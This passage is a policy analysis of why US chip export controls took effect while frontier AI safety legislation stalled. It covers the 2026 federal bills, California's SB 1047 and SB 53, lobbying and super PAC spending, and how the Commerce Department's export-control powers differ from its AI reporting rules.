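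The accord could greatly change what companies do, but it isn't a binding rule because it has no legal force or penalties. All six companies signed it willingly and none has openly broken with it so far, so there is no evidence yet of what it can do to a company that objects. The law clearly gives the administration power over chips, and the bargaining there is about how to use that power, whereas on safety the administration has to rely mostly on what companies will agree to.

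### Federal bills with power to block a model

Congress could give that pressure a legal basis, and the proposals for doing so became much stronger during 2026. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined measures against catastrophic risk with a voluntary federal testing programme and a requirement to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a clause in the draft that would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, such as SB 53.

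The draft soon drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which also called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but judged that, as written, its preemption clause made it worse than no law.

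Bullock's objection is serious. A federal law that replaces SB 53 with something similar adds little, and if the federal version is weaker or badly enforced, the country ends up with less regulation than before. But a federal regulator could do things that three state laws can't, such as drawing on classified intelligence about biological weapons or foreign hackers when it tests a model.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, with two Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the draft had become a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought the act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight.

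The Senate was working on its own proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days after news of the draft, the organisations behind the September letter asked senators for mandatory government standards and independent audits, and urged them to let states go further than the federal rules. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

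Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. If Hashim is right, passing a federal AI safety law would not necessarily make the rules stricter.

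Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, and the proposals that followed the election went further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for one of them on 19 November, and a full draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. The table compares these three proposals with the September Senate draft, using accounts by Stan and by Hashim and colleagues.

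| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirements | Can the government block a release? | Does it override state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Senators from both parties, in talks | Duty of care for AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Not stronger ones |
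| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations and a licence for each advanced model | Yes, and release needs approval first | Not stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Testing by government evaluators inside companies, against government standards | Yes | Not stronger ones |

Each of the three later proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses BIS. The MONITOR Act most resembles export controls because it includes a licensing system. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government could block a dangerous model but would not set binding safety standards in advance, so companies would have less idea what might get a model blocked.

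Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and require them to test a model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Testing before internal use matters if a model could do serious damage inside the company that built it or help build a more dangerous successor. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a company increases its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In practice, the centre could ban fully automated AI research.

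Republican support has not grown as the bills have become stronger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-author, but the revised version has no Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Support may be limited because the new bills no longer preempt stronger state laws, which the White House had wanted since 2025 and earlier drafts offered in return for federal rules. It may also be limited because the bills require more. Democratic control of Congress won't be enough to enact them, because a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

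The current versions also have little time left. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the law would not apply until mid-2028.

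## Why did company opposition stop AI safety rules but not chip controls?

Chip controls and AI safety rules both impose high costs on a few companies, with small benefits spread across everyone else, so that pattern alone cannot explain why the controls took effect while Congress has passed no AI safety law. One difference is that the 2022 controls surprised Nvidia, which could sell its chips elsewhere, whereas AI developers had months to organise against California's SB 1047 and could not have avoided it by finding other customers. Company opposition explains only part of the contrast, because AI developers disagreed among themselves and failed to stop three state laws, and chip companies have won some large concessions.

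### A theory that predicts trouble for both

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes tend to beat large groups with small stakes. A new rule benefits the people it helps whether or not they campaigned for it, so each of them does best by leaving the campaigning to others, and often nobody does it.

Suppose a rule would cost three firms $5 billion each and give 330 million people $60 each. The benefits would total $19.8 billion and the costs $15 billion, so the country would gain $4.8 billion. Suppose also that every $10 million of lobbying shifts the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point. A firm that spends $10 million against the rule saves $50 million on average, even if the other two firms do nothing. A citizen who gives $10 to the campaign for the rule gains, on average, less than a ten-thousandth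 of a cent. Ten cents from everyone would raise $33 million, but no individual has a financial reason to contribute.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that this is because members get something extra for joining, such as the insurance some trade unions provide. Later political scientists added that a rich patron can pay for the campaign, which matters for AI safety.

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, turned this kind of reasoning into a table in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and named each combination.

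| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| A few get the benefits | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, such as unions and employers over labour law | Client politics: an industry quietly gets a favour, such as price supports for farmers |
| Many share the benefits | Entrepreneurial politics: organised opponents face a public with little reason to organise, as with pollution limits | Majoritarian politics: the result depends mostly on what most people want, as with public pensions |

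Wilson thought that policies with concentrated costs could sometimes succeed. He called them "entrepreneurial" because they need a champion who can overcome the organised opposition, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the standard example.

Chip controls and frontier safety rules both belong in the entrepreneurial cell. The controls cost chip designers and toolmakers sales, while any gain in national security goes to the whole country. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that US export controls since 2010 have cut the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, or about $1 billion per company. Safety rules would similarly burden a few developers to protect everyone.

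The theory therefore predicts that both kinds of rule would struggle, and that the chip controls would, if anything, be more likely to stall because they cost companies more. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge over the H20 was 4,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

### Why Nvidia put up so little resistance at first

The chip controls caught Nvidia off guard, so it had little chance to lobby against them beforehand. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that President Biden's staff spent most of his first two years preparing the controls. They told Nvidia privately in August 2022 that it needed licences for its two best chips, and published the full rules that October.

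Nvidia also had very little presence in Washington. It resumed federal lobbying in December 2022, two months after the controls, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a campaign group that wants tighter rules on technology companies. The table compares Nvidia's lobbying spending with that of OpenAI, which first hired federal lobbyists in November 2023. Figures through 2025 come from Issue One's totals, and those for 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

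| Period | Nvidia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First lobbying to end of 2023 | about $0.6 million | about $0.25 million |
| 2024 | $0.64 million | about $1.8 million |
| 2025 | $4.95 million | $2.99 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million | $1.2 million |

Nvidia spent very little on lobbying in 2024 for a company with billions of dollars of sales at stake. Meta spent more than 40 times that amount in 2025. These totals leave out a lot, including most of the value of a chief executive's meetings with the president, but they suggest that Nvidia was slow to lobby as heavily as Olson would have expected.

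Other chip companies lobbied more effectively than Nvidia. The three largest American makers of chipmaking tools, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-connected lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies, arguing that the controls made it harder to compete with foreign rivals. According to The Wire China, they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrowly targeted limits would work, and they kept much of their Chinese business. Nvidia opposed any limit. A former senior Commerce Department official thought it might have done better by arguing about where the limit should be.

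Nvidia had some sympathy inside the government. When officials debated the 2023 rules, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as powerful as the A800. The White House and the other three departments involved rejected the idea.

The controls also had the kind of champions Wilson described. Before 2021, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, had argued for limiting China's access to chips and chipmaking tools. A national commission on AI had done similar work. Several of these people then joined the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra, whom former officials describe as a key architect of the policy. Unlike Nader, who had to win over the public, they mainly had to persuade their colleagues and the president.

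Nvidia also resisted weakly because it lost less than it might have. China provided 21% of its revenue in 2022 and 13% in 2024, but its sales there almost tripled over the same period, according to The Wire China, so its total sales must have grown more than fourfold. Nvidia was selling downgraded chips to China while customers elsewhere bought its best ones as fast as it could supply them. An executive with sales growing that fast may well decide that a long fight with the White House is not worth it.

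That changed when the government stopped sales of the H20, which had few buyers outside China. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and AMD's rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million. By late 2025 Nvidia had five in-house lobbyists, as well as outside firms. Legis1, a legislative tracking service, lists the year's defence bill and the Chip Security Act among the bills they lobbied on.

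### The companies that gained from chip controls

Wilson's table assumes that a rule has clear winners and losers. Miller (2025), a historian of the chip industry, explains in *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* that with chips, this depends on which part of the industry the rule affects. A limit on toolmaking equipment hurts the companies that make the tools but helps American chipmakers by holding back their Chinese competitors. A limit on AI chips hurts Nvidia but helps American cloud companies, which rent out computing power and compete with Chinese firms such as Alibaba for customers.

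These winners did not push for the controls from the start. If they had, the controls would belong in Wilson's interest-group cell and their success would be much less puzzling. Miller notes that hardly any companies publicly supported the earlier rounds, and even those that stood to benefit kept out of the argument. Support arrived only in 2025, after several years of chip shortages, when the Trump administration seemed ready to sell China large numbers of advanced chips. Microsoft and Amazon then backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, which did not become law. The winners therefore cannot explain why the controls began, though they can help explain why the controls have kept strong support in Congress.

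Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a clearer case of a company seeking controls for its own benefit. In April 2026 it was a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict the equipment that Chinese chipmakers can buy, Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*. The bill's targets include two growing Chinese competitors of Micron, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. Micron's chief executive held closed meetings with members of the House and Senate committees involved, and the toolmakers Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron also lobbied on the bill. The House committee voted to advance the bill, TrendForce reported.

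The MATCH Act does look like interest-group politics. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists sponsors from New York, where Micron is building a huge factory, and Idaho, where it has its headquarters. But the Internet Governance Project seems to go too far in saying that special-interest lobbying is the reason Congress has been stricter than President Trump on chip exports. The group lists five export control bills but offers evidence of lobbying by a beneficiary for only one, and the MATCH Act's sponsors also include senators from New Jersey and Nebraska.

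The industry was united against the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the rule applied worldwide, cloud companies that wanted to build data centres abroad had as much reason to object as Nvidia did. Microsoft, Oracle and the technology lobby groups all opposed it, and Nvidia, which had been fairly quiet in public, called it a "regulatory morass". The rule never took hold, whereas the China controls, which divided the industry, mostly survived. This is fairly good evidence that company opposition matters, though Trump's own plans for AI exports also gave him reason to oppose the rule.

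### The fight over SB 1047

The biggest public fight between AI developers and supporters of safety rules was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that required more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 later used the same computing threshold but demanded much less.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a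 violation led to deaths, injuries or serious damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for a model that only just met the cost threshold. For later violations, the limit would have been 30%.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive companies and engineers out of California. Much of the loudest opposition came from investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which would not have had to comply with the bill. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies such as Meta release for anyone to download and modify. The investors worried that these companies might stop releasing models if they became liable for what other people did with them. Several prominent academics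 shared this worry, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in California's congressional delegation also opposed the bill.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk backed it even though it would have applied to his company, xAI. Anthropic at first asked for changes. After Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One of the leading developers was thus willing, if cautiously, to accept binding safety tests before release.

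The legislature passed the bill by wide margins despite the opposition, which a simple reading of Olson would not predict. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it could give people a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

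Those reasons are unlikely to be the full explanation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and also applies regardless of where people use them. It mainly differs in leaving out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. In the meantime, experts Newsom had appointed had recommended an approach centred on transparency, so he may have changed his mind on the merits. But the omitted parts would have burdened developers most, and he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Company opposition most likely helped weaken California's law but could not prevent one.

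The timing also helped the opponents. SB 1047 was public for more than seven months, and opponents could ask for amendments or look for allies at every stage. The October 2022 chip rules took effect without public comment.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors then tried to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg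 Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

Its strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake built a very large fund in 2024, used it to punish candidates who supported stricter rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. The threat can be more useful than the spending, because a member of Congress who fears an expensive campaign may drop a bill without the super PAC doing anything.

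Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the industry's political spending as a textbook case of a small group using its money to drown out the public. It counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few individuals to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. But the total includes Anthropic's money, much of which went to supporters of stricter rules. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network that supports binding rules for frontier developers. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers personally gave to the network's super PACs.

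By Gage's count, super PACs that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million, while those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. This is surprising because in Olson's example the side with diffuse benefits spends almost nothing. The side favouring stricter rules could spend more because most of its money came from patrons, such as AI company employees, unions, party donors and others with strong views or an unusual stake in the outcome, rather than from small donations by millions of worried citizens.

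The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was less of a warning to other politicians than it could have been.

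After that, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Many of their advertisements also had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements can win a politician's gratitude, but they do little to persuade voters to oppose AI regulation.

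Leading the Future's network and an allied super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost by more than four percentage points. Candidates the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Public First's Democrats won, among them Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, but most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican. A candidate's party seems to have predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so these results are weak evidence of what either network can do in a normal year.

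Politicians may still draw conclusions from the super PACs' losses. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that crypto super PACs get much of their influence in Congress from fear of their dominance, and that the losses have reduced this fear. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to also be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs, and thinks a strong safety law could pass early in 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

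Leading the Future did not exist before August 2025, so it cannot explain why Congress had passed no safety law by then. Its launch also did not stop SB 53, which became law the following month, or the RAISE Act, which became law in December. Its influence is most plausible in 2026, when federal bills were moving and members of Congress faced an election. Even then, the bipartisan talks in the Senate had other obstacles, including the argument over state laws. Money may matter more in the states, where most of the binding rules are. Meta alone set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

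Developers' opposition is harder to measure because they are split. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than either Nvidia or OpenAI, but it supports chip controls and has backed some safety rules. Its positions may be sincere and still serve its interests. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic no sales of its own, and a large company can pay for safety tests more easily than a small one. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. Other critics thought the bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 was too weak. Nvidia tried to connect the two debates by dismissing supporters of the GAIN AI Act as "doomers" who exaggerate the dangers of AI. This puzzled the Republicans who had proposed the act.

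### Did lobbying loosen the chip controls in 2025?

The decisions to let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200 to China could mean that Olson was right about chips after all, and that Nvidia needed about three years to organise.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang had kept away from Washington until Trump won the 2024 election, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. He then courted the president in person. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the technology industry's lobbying as a mix of record spending, White House visits and frequent flattery. When Trump called Nvidia's H20 chip "obsolete" in August 2025, two analysts told The Wire China that his remark sounded much like what Nvidia was saying in private.

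Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) interprets the change as a victory for business leaders over security officials within the administration. When the administration asked for advice on AI policy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the best American AI hardware. Within months, the commerce secretary said on television that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. This was close to Huang's argument that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them.

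The rival explanation is that Trump loosened the chip controls because he wanted a trade deal with China. He seems to have bargained with the controls on chip design software that summer, so he might have loosened the chip controls even if Nvidia had never lobbied. China's control of rare earths, which American manufacturers and the military need, gave him a strong reason to make concessions.

Neither account fits the evidence perfectly. If allowing H20 and H200 sales was a concession to Beijing, it is odd that Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. If Nvidia had written the policy, it would hardly have chosen to give the government 15% or 25% of the proceeds, and it would have asked for permission to sell Blackwell too. The timing of Nvidia's lobbying also fits the second account poorly. Its spending was still low in the spring of 2025, when it was trying to save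 the H20, and tripled only in the quarter when the licences came through. By then much of the lobbying was aimed at Congress, where the GAIN AI Act threatened to undo what Huang had won from the president.

Changes inside the government probably also mattered. In 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had lost to a group of officials who understood the technology and had the president's support. In 2025 Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had helped design the Biden controls. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. Some officials told The Wire China that this left policy on Chinese technology to the president's whims.

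The most plausible account combines these explanations. Trump was willing to trade away some controls, few experts remained to object, and Huang gave him a reason to think selling the chips was good for the United States. Lobbying probably affected which chips Nvidia could sell and when, but five million dollars of it would have achieved much less under a president who was unwilling to negotiate over the controls. Huang also had to persuade only Trump, because the president could loosen the rules without a vote in Congress, just as Biden had imposed them without one.

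## Was it enough that export control law already existed?

Existing law let the Biden administration restrict chip exports quickly and without a vote in Congress. That largely explains how the controls began, but it does much less to explain why they lasted. Biden's officials also used existing laws to support three rules on AI models and cloud computing, and none of those rules survived Trump's return to office in any useful form.

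### Who has to win a vote

ECRA let BIS control AI chips without a new law, so companies that disliked the controls had no bill to amend, delay or block.

Opponents of a bill have many chances to stop it. A committee chair can leave it off the agenda, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it, and the president can veto it. But when an agency already has the power to act, these same obstacles make it hard for Congress to overturn the agency's rule. To overturn the 2022 controls, Nvidia would have had to persuade the administration to drop them or get Congress to pass a law that Biden would probably have vetoed.

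Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that existing law is one reason the United States relies so heavily on export controls. Congress has given presidents wide economic powers, many of them dating from the Cold War, and the main limits on how they use export controls are "more political than legal".

Unlike the export controls, subsidies for the American chip industry needed a vote because the money had to come from Congress. The CHIPS and Science Act included $52.7 billion for the industry. An early version was close to passing the Senate in June 2021, but Biden could not sign the final act until August 2022, even though the industry wanted the money. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, treats the subsidies and the export controls as two parts of one strategy.

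The other case is American investment in Chinese technology. Congress could not agree on a bill to restrict it, so in August 2023 Biden issued an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

### Two letters and a rule

BIS began with its quickest tool, the is-informed letter. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, including Hong Kong, according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The restriction also covered Russia, and AMD received a similar notice. The public found out five days later, when Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as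 Fortune (2022) reported.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. Because the test is risk, BIS did not have to show that any particular shipment had gone to the Chinese army.

Such a letter binds only one company, so its competitors can keep selling similar products until they get letters of their own. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported a lawyer's complaint that BIS was sending a growing number of these letters for items not on the control list and treating companies unequally. In the autumn of 2022, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) had to ask Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo for copies of the letters to check whether BIS was applying the new restrictions fairly.

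The October rule extended the restrictions to every exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced it on 7 October, and the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day. Limits on Americans helping Chinese factories make advanced chips followed on 12 October, and the controls on AI chips on 21 October. The public had until 12 December to comment, by which time the whole rule had been in force for more than seven weeks. American toolmakers reacted within days, halting equipment installation in Chinese factories and withdrawing their workers, according to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*.

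The comments could still change minor details of the rule. BIS had allowed many foreign and American companies to keep using Chinese factories to assemble and test advanced chips for customers outside China until April 2023, and it asked whether they needed more time. But companies were now arguing for exceptions to a rule that already applied to them, a much weaker position than arguing over whether to have the rule at all.

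### The missing comment period

Most federal agencies cannot work this fast. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This often takes a year or more. Companies learn from the proposal exactly what the agency plans, and they use the time to submit technical objections and cost estimates, find allies in Congress and prepare to sue.

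Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts the government's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements on rulemaking and hearings, and from its provisions on court review, with a few exceptions. The president must tell one committee in each chamber of Congress about planned changes to the Export Administration Regulations and explain the reasons, but neither committee can block the changes.

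Congress had given export controls a similar exemption long before ECRA. The earlier statute, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also stated that Congress intended new controls to be opened for public comment before taking effect, "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 has no such statement. The old wording was probably too weak to have stopped the October rule, but it would at least have given companies a provision to cite.

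ECRA does contain one route, section 1758, under which the government must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that need controls and seek public comment before controlling them. Steinfeld writes that BIS has to seek comments when it designates controlled technologies, but the October rule suggests that this is true only when BIS chooses to use section 1758. BIS wrote that it was avoiding that route for chipmaking equipment because it urgently needed to counter China's actions.

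BIS also claimed the APA's own exemption for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". It might therefore have moved just as quickly without ECRA's special procedure, as long as some law allowed it to restrict the chips. On the same military and foreign affairs grounds, BIS did not treat the rule as a "significant regulatory action", a label that brings a White House review of costs and benefits and gives companies another chance to object.

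### The same bureau asks AI developers for reports

A year later, the Biden administration tried to apply an existing law to AI developers. The reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government gather information to study whether American industry can support national defence.

BIS, which had the job of collecting the information, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. So for about a year the federal government had a frontier AI safety rule, though it only required companies to report.

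BIS then tried to make the reports regular. Its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or planned to do so within six months. The rule would also have covered anyone with a very large computing cluster, defined mainly as one capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster could reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

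After each notice, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. They would have covered how the company protected its training runs and model weights from theft, and what it had found in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. BIS was particularly interested in whether models could copy themselves, find security flaws in software, or help people make biological weapons. A company that stopped this work would have had to confirm every quarter for seven quarters that it had stopped before it could end its reporting.

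BIS thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and estimated that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a minor expense for a company training a frontier model. The proposal would not have required models to pass any test or delayed their release.

The two rules came from the same bureau, and the one that asked less of companies took the slower route.

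| | Chip rule, October 2022 | AI reporting proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main statute | ECRA | DPA |
| What companies had to do | Get a licence to sell to China, which BIS would usually refuse | Send quarterly reports and answer questions |
| Public comments | Due after the rule took effect | Due before BIS could finish the rule |
| "Significant regulatory action"? | No | Yes |
| Took effect | Within 14 days of the announcement | Never |

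Critics attacked the legal basis for requiring the reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, questioned whether a Cold War law for national defence could support testing and reporting duties in an order largely about wider harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs. BIS had anticipated some of this criticism in its proposal, arguing that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to attack. It also wanted to know what hostile states or terrorists might do with similar models.

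BIS's argument seems reasonable for a survey, since the DPA expressly allows the government to study industries that matter for defence. The argument weakens as the reporting becomes permanent and more about public safety. A power to gather information also does not include a power to block a model based on what the government learns.

Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the proposal. The reporting duty ended because the president did not want it. BIS could probably have kept sending surveys under the DPA, which was still in force, as was the 2012 executive order that had passed the act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department.

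### The rule for cloud customers

Presidents of both parties signed orders supporting the second AI rule. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make it harder for foreign hackers to use American cloud computing services. He based the order on IEEPA and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. Biden's AI order later added a duty to report foreign customers who were training large AI models.

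The department combined the two in a proposal in January 2024, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to check the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. They would also have had to report to the government any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to investigate. The commerce secretary could also have restricted customers from particular countries, as Arnold & Porter (2024) notes.

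Lawyers who advise technology companies warned that the proposal could be a heavy burden. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, pointed to its "expansive" definition of a cloud service, which covered businesses such as domain name services that nobody uses to train a model. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Almost a year later, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

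This case counts against the idea that existing authority was enough, because it shows that an agency can have a law that permits a rule and still not finish writing it. The proposal had a statute behind it, dealt with foreign customers and national security, and began with an order from Trump, but more than four years after that order it was still not a rule. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, which Dille reported, went back to export law and does not require cloud providers to identify every foreign customer.

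### The control on model weights

The best test is the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, because BIS issued it on the same legal basis as the October 2022 chip controls, through an interim final rule under ECRA. Steinfeld notes that this was the first American control on exporting model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was meant to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models out of China. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so the control did not affect models that anyone could already download.

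Most of the argument over the Diffusion Rule was about chip sales to friendly countries, but the Commerce Department dropped the control on model weights along with the rest of the rule in May 2025. By then the Export Control Reform Act had been the legal basis for the China chip controls for two and a half years. If the statute were enough to keep those controls in place, it should have kept the control on weights in place too.

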